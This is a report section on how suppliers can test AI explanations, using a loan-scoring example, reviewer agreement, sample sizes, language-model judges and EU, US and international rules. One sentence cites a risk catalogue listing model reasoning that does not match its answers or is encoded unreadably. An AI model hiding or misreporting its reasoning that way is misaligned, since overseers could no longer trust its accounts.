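Testers first write down the claim made for the explanation and who will use it. Stumpf and colleagues likewise advise evaluators to settle an explanation's goal, task and stakeholders first. A lender might claim that its explanation shows each refused applicant every single change to the form that would have reversed the decision. Testers can check that claim, but not one as vague as "the explanation makes the model transparent".

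What counts as a defect depends on how the claim is worded. Suppose the lender uses the original loan model and refuses anyone who scores 60 or more. An applicant with high debt, a missed payment and short job tenure scores 80, and no single change brings the score below 60. The correct explanation is that one change would not have been enough. A list of Shapley values would divide the score accurately but still fail this test.

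Next, the testers draw a sample of ordinary, borderline and wrong outputs. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for UK public bodies, recommends boundary cases for testing rules, such as an income of exactly £20,000 when the rule requires less than that. Borderline cases are also useful for testing explanations, because small changes to the input can reverse the output. Wrong outputs need a separate group because users may rely on the explanation to notice the mistake. A random sample of 100 outputs from a model that is right 95% of the time would include only about five wrong ones. The closest precedent for sampling them separately is Hase and Bansal's balanced prediction test.

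A sample like this overstates how often defects occur in ordinary use, so the testers have to weight the results. Suppose they find the following:

| Group | Share of all outputs | Explanations checked | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 60 | 3 (5%) |
| Borderline | 10% | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Wrong | 5% | 20 | 6 (30%) |

Thirteen of the 100 explanations are defective, but the estimated defect rate for all outputs is about 8% (0.85 × 5 + 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 30). The 30% rate for wrong outputs should have its own line in the results, since an overall average would hide it.

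Domain experts then rate each explanation. The UK framework lists expert review among its checks for explainability. Interviews by Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, illustrate the need for it. In one example, an engineer lacked the medical knowledge to interpret explanations of a model's decisions about medical texts.

A written rubric tells the experts what to look for. Nauta and colleagues identify 12 properties of a good explanation, including correctness and compactness, which could serve as headings. Most suppliers will need only the ones that bear on their claim. For the lender, a short rubric of yes-or-no questions might be enough:

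| Question | What a reviewer needs to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the explanation state the applicant's details correctly? | The application form |
| Is the wording specific and free of jargon? | The explanation |
| Would each change it names really reverse the decision? | The model's output after that change |
| Does it leave out any other single change that would? | The model's outputs after every single change |

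### Seeded errors, users and release

The testers also mix in false explanations without telling the reviewers which ones are false. They can use another applicant's explanation, reverse the direction of each feature's effect, list random features or write text that contains no information. This step comes from experiments such as those in which Adebayo and colleagues planted hospital tags and Amarasinghe and colleagues showed random features to fraud analysts. The official guidance used in this report does not include it.

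The share of seeded errors that reviewers catch estimates the share of real defects they would catch. The estimate will be too high if the seeded errors are cruder than the real ones. It is also imprecise when few errors are seeded. For example, if reviewers catch 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from 44% to 97%.

Experts can't tell the supplier how other people will use an explanation, so the next step is to watch the intended users at work. The UK framework recommends comprehension checks and pilots, which might show, for example, that explanations confused users in 3 out of 10 cases. It also points out that AI systems may exclude people with dyslexia or learning disabilities by assuming fluent reading. The supplier needs to recruit participants who represent the intended users. Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024) surveyed 124 papers with user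 studies of explanations in recommender systems, which suggest things such as products and films, and found that the participants often did not represent the systems' real users.

To test explanations by watching users, a supplier needs to give them a task. A loan officer might decide real past cases, while an applicant might say what they would change before applying again. Stumpf and colleagues recommend assessing people's understanding before and after they see explanations. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) adds that the comparison should include a condition without explanations, and that cheaper tests can narrow down the methods first.

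The supplier should set its release threshold before testing begins. Under the UK framework, teams should document target values during planning and finish major tests with a recommendation to deploy, deploy with conditions or rework. The framework includes no figure for explanations. Testing under it should be as rigorous as the possible harm warrants, so a lender could reasonably demand a lower defect rate for letters to refused applicants than for a tool that only its developers use.

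The testers repeat the process after each model change. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that a model's performance changes every time developers retrain it with new data, and that they generally cannot predict how or by how much. Caraker and colleagues' results suggest that retraining can change the explanations too. Reusing some cases from the previous test lets the testers compare the two versions. The other cases should be new, because developers may have corrected the old ones individually without fixing the underlying fault.

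### Agreement and sample size

Suppose two reviewers each accept or reject the same 100 explanations:

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer accepts** | 80 | 10 |
| **First reviewer rejects** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 85 explanations, which sounds good. But the first reviewer accepts 90 and the second accepts 85, so they would agree on most of them even if they decided at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which compares language models with human raters, gives the formula as

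$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Here

$$P_e=0.90\times0.85+0.10\times0.15=0.78,\qquad \kappa=\frac{0.85-0.78}{1-0.78}\approx0.32.$$

The reviewers reached about a third of the agreement possible beyond chance. For comparison, *Judge's Verdict* reports an average kappa of 0.80 between people rating the accuracy of answers, which may be an easier task.

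Kappa is low here partly because both reviewers reject so few explanations. If they had each rejected about half and still agreed on 85, kappa would be about 0.70. It therefore helps to look at the rejections directly. Of the 20 explanations that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only five. The other 15 will often reveal a question in the rubric that the two reviewers read differently. After rewording it, the reviewers should rate a new sample. A high kappa would still not show that they are right, since both can accept the same false explanation.

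A clean result also proves less than it seems to. If a share *p* of all explanations is defective, a random sample of *n* contains no defects with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest defect rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a supplier checks 100 randomly chosen explanations and finds no defects, it can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below 3%. A lender that sends out 50,000 explanations a year could therefore pass this check and still send out nearly 1,500 defective ones. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, it would have to check 299 explanations and find no defects. If only 20 of the explanations checked are for wrong outputs, and none of them is defective, the defect rate for that group could still be as high as 14%.

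These figures assume that reviewers notice every defect. Suppose they catch only half of the deliberately planted errors, and real defects are equally hard to spot. If they then find no defects in 100 explanations, the upper limit on the defect rate doubles to about 6%. Suppliers should compare this limit, rather than the number of defects found, with their release threshold.

### Reviewers who see only the explanation

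The most serious mistake in a manual test is to show reviewers only the explanation and ask whether it is right. They can then judge only its plausibility, meaning whether it sounds right.

The second loan model ignores missed payments, but with the conditional baseline, its explanation gives 12 points to the applicant's missed payment. An experienced loan officer would probably accept this as an account of how the model works, because missed payments do predict default. Both reviewers might accept it, with a perfect kappa. But anyone who reran the model without the missed payment would see that the score stayed the same.

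Experts may also reject an accurate explanation because the model's reason is bad. The rubric should therefore let reviewers record separately whether the model's reason is bad and whether the explanation misreports it.

Official guidance doesn't always distinguish testing an explanation from testing the model. The UK framework calls for explanations to be accurate, complete and useful, but in one of its examples, domain experts judge whether a model's feature importances make sense. The Department of Defense guidebook calls for test teams to check that a model makes decisions for the right reasons, and describes LIME and Shapley values as ways to do this. Both checks can reveal a bad model if the explanations are faithful to it, so someone has to test faithfulness first.

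Stumpf and colleagues put technical checks of fidelity and stability before any user study. In a manual test, the simplest way to run these checks is to give reviewers a tool that changes the input and reruns the model, or a table of results from such runs. Reviewers need one of these to answer the last two questions in the lender's rubric. To check a claim about what happens inside the model, such as which features of its internal activity matter, reviewers need results from tests that alter those features, because rerunning the model with new inputs is not enough.

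### Satisfaction questionnaires

Questionnaires are an easy way to include users, but satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to what people have learned. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the age at which hypothetical retirees should claim US Social Security benefits to receive the largest total payout. During practice, one group received informative explanations of the best age, another received explanations that added no information, and a third received none. All three groups then took a test without help.

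The group with informative explanations made significantly smaller errors than the group with empty ones, and earned larger accuracy bonuses than either of the other groups. Empty explanations were no better than none. But people were equally satisfied with the empty and informative explanations, so a supplier that relied on the questionnaire could have released either. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so the study tested the questionnaire rather than any explanation method. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports the same result for chess puzzles, where satisfaction did not differ between empty and useful explanations but puzzle scores did.

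*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that the best predictors of satisfaction were how feasible people considered an explanation and how much they trusted it. People can rate a false explanation highly on both. Scores are also difficult to compare between products because the questionnaires vary. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 user studies, found a lack of validation, standardisation and documentation, and called for validated questionnaires.

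Testers learn more from a questionnaire when they pair it with a task. Stumpf and colleagues cite the statement "I can predict how the model will behave", and people rate how far they agree with it. Testers can then ask the same people to predict some outputs. Those who agree strongly but predict badly have learned to feel confident without understanding the model, which is a worse result than admitted confusion. Questionnaires are also a reasonable way to find out which words people don't understand.

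### Language models as judges

Suppliers increasingly use language models instead of people to rate explanations. The models' ratings can agree closely with human ones, but newer results suggest that the models are better at some questions than others.

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4, in the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user, to rate explanations from five methods, including SHAP and LIME, on eight qualities such as clarity and faithfulness. As a check, 48 people recruited online each rated six explanations of a single case, about whether a telephone customer would leave. The rank correlation between their ratings and the model's was 0.69, which is fairly strong, but one case is a narrow basis for trusting the model's ratings in others.

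The faithfulness ratings are more doubtful. For SHAP and LIME, they had a correlation of −0.13 with a removal test, so explanations that GPT-5.4 rated as more faithful tended to do slightly worse. Removal tests have their own faults, so this result alone doesn't prove the ratings wrong. But GPT-5.4 couldn't run the model it was asked about. It saw the prediction, some of the input, the type of model and the name of the explanation method. The choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the faithfulness ratings, so GPT-5.4 may largely have been rating each method's reputation. A model judge that sees only the explanation has the same problem as a human reviewer, and the problem may be worse if the judge was trained on thousands of papers that praise SHAP.

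The ratings correlated strongly (0.75) with how stable an explanation's ranking of features was under small changes to the input. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may partly reflect the difference between SHAP and LIME, since SHAP's explanations were generally both more stable and more highly rated.

Model judges seem most reliable on qualities that anyone can see in the text. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) compared a judge with people on nine measures of explanations for image classifications, using 192 items that two people each scored independently. The judge's agreement with people was 0.92 for conciseness and 0.90 for comprehensibility, on a measure that gives credit for near misses.

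*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) used three language models as judges to rate the trustworthiness and coherence of language models' self-explanations. No judge's ratings correlated significantly with those in a user study. The highest correlations were about 0.5, but the reported significance levels imply only about 12 data points, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. The choice of judge also mattered. On trustworthiness, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B agreed closely (0.86), while Gemma3-27B agreed with neither.

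A supplier that uses a model judge should compare the judge's ratings with people's on each question in the supplier's own rubric. *Judge's Verdict* proposes that the judge's average kappa with people should be within one standard deviation of the average kappa between people. Seeded errors can also show whether the judge catches false explanations, which agreement with human reviewers cannot show if the reviewers miss them too.

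### What suppliers do in practice

Outsiders know little about how suppliers carry out these tests. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied research papers on recommender systems for its report *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (February 2025), partly because developers do not always make their own methods public. It found five approaches: case studies, comparative evaluations, parameter tuning, surveys and operational evaluations.

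The papers tested whether systems matched their designers' specifications (correctness) far more often than whether they worked as intended in the real world (effectiveness). Werner (2025), in *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards*, reports that 88% of the papers used case studies and 63% used comparative evaluations, which mainly concern correctness, but only 19% used surveys and 4% used operational evaluations. Many papers used more than one approach. CSET cautions that the pattern may not hold in other research areas, and researchers' habits are only indirect evidence of what companies do.

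Surveys of people who use explanation methods give a more direct view. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. They could choose several answers on how they had evaluated their explanations:

| Method | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44% |
| Ran sanity checks | 38% |
| Used quantitative metrics | 35% |
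| Did not evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 24% |
| Ran a user study | 12% |

The most common check measures plausibility if the expert sees only the explanation. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% of respondents said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a major difficulty. About three-quarters still considered the explanations at least moderately helpful, though the researchers acknowledge that satisfied users may have been more willing to take part. Only 9% named compliance with regulations as a goal.

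Dhaini and colleagues reported similar but less optimistic findings from interviews with 15 people who worked with explanations of language-processing models. Most worked in industry, at companies that included a delivery platform and a financial firm. Eleven said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. Interviewees commonly had trouble judging the quality of explanations, which they blamed on the lack of agreed metrics, benchmarks and known right answers.

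For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine people, including five research scientists at large technology companies. These interviews are the closest to suppliers' current practice. The industry participants said they almost always use automated judges by default to evaluate open-ended text, because their work moves quickly and human ratings are often infeasible. Academics were more willing to collect human ratings. One professor typically has people rate a small part of the data and compares their ratings with the automated scores.

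People in these interviews still read explanations themselves, but only a small number. One described the usual practice as sampling examples, "which is not very satisfactory". Participants also suggested using the automated scores to choose which examples to read, such as those with low scores. Reading low-scoring explanations is an efficient way to find defects that the judge has detected, but it misses defects in explanations that the judge scores highly. Also reading a random sample of high-scoring explanations would address this with little extra work.

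Hossain and colleagues built a tool for this kind of reading. It shows the distribution of three automated scores, lets users filter the explanations and displays the evidence behind each score. In a test, 16 researchers and practitioners spotted more potential problems using it than using a spreadsheet-style display, although some preferred the simpler display for close reading. Three of the nine people interviewed beforehand had not evaluated explanations directly and drew on related work such as judging translations, so the interviews are only a rough guide to how people evaluate explanations in practice.

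Detailed accounts from named companies are harder to find. Feedzai's account of its fraud experiments is the most complete, and Anthropic has published tests of its natural language autoencoders. Both companies have research teams that publish papers, so they are probably not typical suppliers.

### Can suppliers test their own explanations?

A supplier can run the model as often as it likes, alter its internal activity, retrain it and look up the training data. It can also plant a fault and check whether the explanations reveal it. Someone who receives only the outputs and explanations can do none of this.

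The supplier profits from a good result and makes every choice in the procedure. Even an honest supplier could soften the claim, leave out difficult cases, use seeded errors that are easy to spot or move the threshold. It could also test repeatedly until a version passes. If 3% of a system's explanations are defective and the supplier will release the system if it finds no defects in a sample of 100, the chance of passing is about 5%. If the supplier tries five equally bad versions, each on a new sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. The team may then sincerely believe that it has found the version that works.

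Stumpf and colleagues leave open who should audit a system. They mention accredited bodies such as Germany's TÜV, regulators and interested individuals, including the developer, and ask only that the auditor be as objective as possible. Objectivity is hard for a developer who has a release date to meet. Feedzai's disappointing results show that a company can publish findings against its own interest, but readers can't tell how many companies ran similar tests and didn't publish the results.

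The UK framework provides for external assessors to review the evidence that a project team has collected. They can find gaps in that evidence but may not see the cases that the team left out. The Department of Defense guidebook, written for government test teams, goes further and calls for involving them from early in development, when they can still influence what information a system records for testing.

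A supplier without an outside test team can still limit its own discretion. It can set the claim, the sampling rule and the threshold in a dated document, report every version it tested, and let someone outside the project choose the final sample and the seeded errors. An outsider who can also rerun the model could independently check faithfulness, the most important part.

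## What laws and standards ask of suppliers

A law or standard on AI explanations can contain three separate duties: to provide an explanation, to build a system whose outputs people can interpret, and to test that the explanation or the system works as intended. The duty to explain usually falls on the organisation that makes the decision, which may have bought the model from a supplier. Explicit duties to test explanations are much harder to find.

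### The AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which include AI for assessing people's creditworthiness but not AI for detecting financial fraud. The Act divides the duties between the supplier and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If a software company sells a loan model to a bank, the company is the supplier and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own model is both supplier and deployer.

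Article 13 requires suppliers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 13 does not require suppliers to add an explanation method, such as LIME or Shapley values.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the supplier to deliver the system in a form that lets overseers interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of automation bias. These aims can conflict. In several of the decision tests, explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice, so adding explanations to help overseers interpret the output may also increase their automation bias.

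Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to an explanation from the deployer. If a bank refuses a loan on the basis of a high-risk system's output, the applicant can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not require an account of how the model computed its score. The bank will still depend on its supplier for much of the information.

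None of these three articles mentions testing an explanation. Article 9 comes closest, because it requires suppliers to test high-risk systems before release to ensure that they meet the Act's requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14. Suppliers must set metrics and thresholds in advance that suit the system's purpose. This implies a duty to test whether deployers can interpret the output, but the supplier chooses the test and the threshold for passing.

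### When the duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. It has been in force since 27 July 2026.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 9, 13 and 14, for listed uses such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 9, 13 and 14, for AI covered by product safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
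| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |

The date for Article 86 is less certain than the others. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in a different chapter and the Omnibus did not amend it, so the Act's general starting date appears to apply. However, the rules that define which systems are high-risk were postponed, so it is unclear how an applicant could rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

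The new rules also exempt many existing systems. If a supplier lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A loan model released in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Articles 13 and 14 for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

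The Omnibus also strengthens supervision of some AI systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The European Commission's AI Office can order the companies it supervises to provide access to these systems and explain them, and it can appoint independent auditors. An auditor with this access could test a supplier's explanations, although the Omnibus does not specify how.

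### The right to meaningful information

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, with meaningful information about the logic involved. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the personal data, must provide this explanation.

The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. The Austrian court that referred the case said the information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was good.

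The Court ruled that the controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. If the controller claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

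The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be faithful and understandable, but sets no test for either. A counterfactual is at least easy to check by running the model again. In the original loan example, an authority with access to the model could confirm in seconds that paying off the debt alone would not lower the applicant's score.

The duty can also apply to suppliers of credit scores. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it. A supplier that only sells software and processes no personal data for its own purposes would normally not be the controller.

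### The European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance

The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (November 2025) calls interpretability and explainability prerequisites for complying with data protection law. To reduce the risk of a system that nobody can interpret or explain, it suggests documenting the system well, considering techniques such as LIME or SHAP, and analysing the outputs statistically.

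The guidance lists this risk under several stages of a system's life, including validation and monitoring, but does not say how to test an explanation at any of them. It advises institutions buying AI to ask the supplier how the system handles explainability, how the supplier tested the model and what the results were. Most of the metrics it suggests requesting compare error rates between groups of people. An annex lists about 30 benchmarks for tasks such as translation, speech recognition and medical imaging, none of which measures the quality of explanations.

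The EDPS gives the example of a LIME heatmap of a chest X-ray, which it says helps radiologists understand the model's reasoning. This implies that the heatmap is both faithful to the model and useful to radiologists, but the guidance offers no test of either. In the experiment described earlier, neurosurgeons' accuracy did not improve significantly when they received heatmaps from another method, SmoothGrad.

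The EDPS states that the guidance is not a set of compliance guidelines and that its lists are not exhaustive. An institution could follow the guidance fully and still buy a system with SHAP explanations without ever finding out whether the explanations were accurate.

### Adverse action notices in the United States

The US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to entitle credit applicants to the principal reasons for a refusal. Regulation B sets out the details, and the document stating the reasons is called an adverse action notice. The creditor must provide the reasons even if another company supplied the model.

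The official interpretation of Regulation B requires the reasons a creditor gives to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But it does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it may choose its own method of selecting reasons. The interpretation also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

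Shanklin and colleagues explain that Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination, reasoning that lenders who must state their reasons are less likely to discriminate. It also wanted them to show applicants where they fell short and let them correct errors in their records. A false explanation defeats both purposes, because it can hide discrimination behind an acceptable reason or send the applicant to check the wrong entry.

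The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. In the 2022 circular, it noted that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so creditors that use them must be able to validate the approximation. This came close to an explicit duty to test. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in 2025, along with other guidance.

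The Act, Regulation B's notice requirements and the passages of the official interpretation described above remain in force, so creditors must still give accurate reasons. However, the CFPB does not tell them in any current circular to validate the method that produces those reasons. In April 2026 the CFPB removed a separate part of Regulation B, the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group.

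### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, proposed for writing these notices. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
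3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors.
4. State the factors with the largest contributions as the principal reasons.

The score is the log-odds of default, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where *p* is the predicted probability that the applicant will default. A higher score is worse for the applicant.

The choice of reference profile can change the stated reason. Suppose a simple model adds up risk points for two factors:

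| Factor | Applicant | Barely approved profile | Strong profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Age of accounts | 25 | 10 | 8 |

In the comparison with the barely approved profile, debt contributes 5 points to the difference and the age of the accounts contributes 15, so the notice would list the age of the accounts. In the comparison with the strong profile, debt contributes 30 points and the age of the accounts contributes 17, so the notice would list debt.

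Shanklin and colleagues find good support for a reference close to the standard for approval. In a notice, the lender explains why it refused an application instead of approving it, and applicants need to know where they fell short of qualifying. One of the official interpretation's two example methods compares the applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score, but the other uses the average of all applicants, so the support is not conclusive. The bank's procedure allows a reference close to the approval standard, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature.

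The law gives less guidance on factors that work together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the available credit) raise the log-odds by 4, but only if both are present. Late payments and recent credit inquiries each raise the log-odds independently.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in score if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
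| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the utilisation figure was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help more than correcting either stated factor.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem. But in the original loan example, the notice would then list only short job tenure and omit the debt and the missed payment, which cause most of the score.

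One argument for Shapley values is that they divide the score among the factors, which avoids counting a joint effect twice. However, Regulation B does not define a principal reason as the factor with the largest share of the score, and the aim of helping applicants find consequential errors can be a reason to use a different method. Shanklin and colleagues do not settle which method to use, but argue that a lender should have to justify its choice.

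They also work out the faithfulness test implied by the bank's procedure. Let *N* be the *k* factors named in a notice, and let *D* be a randomly chosen group of factors that the tester resets to the reference, with group sizes weighted as in a standard method of calculating Shapley values. The notice's score is then

$$\operatorname{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\right).$$

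A notice does well on this test if the applicant's score tends to fall further when the tester resets more of the named factors. The bank's procedure always selects one of the best-performing notices of a given length. A lender could therefore report a perfect result without learning whether the procedure chose the right reasons, so an auditor would need a different test.

### International standards and NIST's frameworks

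In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a voluntary technical specification on the explainability and interpretability of AI systems. A technical specification has a lower status than a full international standard. This one describes approaches and methods for meeting the explanation needs of different groups, such as developers and users. A supplier can use it to choose a method, but it does not set a minimum score for explanations.

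NIST's four principles, published in 2021, are also voluntary:

- **Explanation:** the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs.
- **Meaningful:** the intended users can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

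In its principles, NIST deliberately separates giving an explanation from giving a good one. A system can satisfy the explanation principle with false or unintelligible reasons, although it would then fail the principle on accuracy or the one on meaning. NIST does not prescribe how to measure accuracy or meaning.

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations explain, validate and document their models. The accompanying playbook suggests testing explanations before deployment and asking users and affected people whether they are accurate, clear and understandable. Their answers are good evidence of whether an explanation is clear, but can show only that it is plausible, not that it is accurate. The framework does not set a level of acceptable risk, so each organisation chooses its own pass mark.

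### European standards and a catalogue for their authors

European harmonised standards could eventually fill some of the gaps in the AI Act. If the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, suppliers that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. In 2023, the European Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including transparency and human oversight, originally due by April 2025. The standards were late, and the EU gave the delay as one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules in July 2026.

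The standards will matter a great deal for systems such as loan models, because suppliers will assess these systems themselves. Among the uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems can currently require an assessment by an outside body. Without a standard, a loan model's supplier must decide for itself what Article 13 requires and whether its system complies.

Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their 2024 catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI partly for the people who draft these standards, and put its entries in the public domain so that drafters can copy them. The catalogue lists the misread and manipulated explanations described earlier as sources of risk. It also covers written reasoning that does not match a model's answer, and reasoning that a model encodes in a form people cannot read.

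The catalogue lists the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, which scramble the model or its training labels, as a measure against unreliable explanation methods. These tests are specific enough to include in a standard, but passing them is weak evidence of faithfulness. Adebayo and colleagues also developed them for heatmaps of image classifiers, whereas the catalogue covers general-purpose models, many of which produce explanations in prose.

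The entries describe each measure but don't specify when a supplier should use it or what result would be good enough. The catalogue also quotes the Commission's definition of the "state of the art", which covers accepted good practice but not necessarily experimental research. This definition makes it hard to write a standard for testing explanations, because researchers still disagree about which metrics are valid.

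### Does any text set a method or a pass mark?

None of these texts sets a pass mark for explanations, and none makes a particular test of them compulsory.

| Text | Who it applies to | Give an explanation | Make outputs interpretable | Test explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Supplier | No | Required | Implied by Article 9 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Required | No | No |
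| GDPR, Article 15 | Controller | Required | No | No |
| US adverse action rules | Creditor | Required | No | No |
| EDPS guidance | EU institutions | Advised | Advised | No specific test |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Anyone, voluntarily | Guidance | Guidance | No required score |
| NIST principles and framework | Anyone, voluntarily | Advised | Advised | Advised |
| Gipiškis and colleagues' catalogue | Authors of standards | No | No | Randomisation tests described |

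Inaccurate explanations can be unlawful even where no law requires testing them. A US lender that states the wrong reasons breaks Regulation B whether or not it tested them. But the applicant sees only the notice and is unlikely to discover the mistake, so in practice the lender's own testing may be the only safeguard.

### Fixed metrics or tests chosen by use

Fixed metrics would make suppliers' results comparable and easier for regulators to check. They would also stop a supplier from trying several metrics and reporting the most flattering one. Shanklin and colleagues cite research suggesting that the ambiguity of post hoc explanations lets suppliers choose explanations that are hard to contest, and letting them choose the metric as well adds to that problem. Small companies would benefit too, since few have the resources to work out what a vague legal requirement means.

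Choosing a metric is difficult because common faithfulness scores conflict, the right one depends on what the reader wants to know, and suppliers could learn to exploit whichever one a regulator picked, for instance by blurring heatmaps. These are reasons to choose tests according to how the explanation will be used, an approach Shanklin and colleagues support. They recommend that anyone who evaluates an explanation publish the choices behind the test and the reasons for them, so that others can challenge both.

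One way to combine the two approaches is to set a test for one narrow use. For adverse action notices, a regulator could require lenders to reset the stated factors to an approved reference and check whether the model would then approve the application. In the loan example, suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores 60 or more. A notice that names debt and job tenure would fail because resetting them would lower the score only to 60. A notice that names debt and the missed payment would pass because the score would fall to 20.

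This test would go further than current US law, which does not require the stated reasons to be enough to reverse the decision. It would also need a limit on the number of reasons, because a notice that lists every factor would always pass. With a limit of four, some applicants would have too many problems for any notice to pass, so the lender would have to tell them that correcting the stated factors would not be enough.
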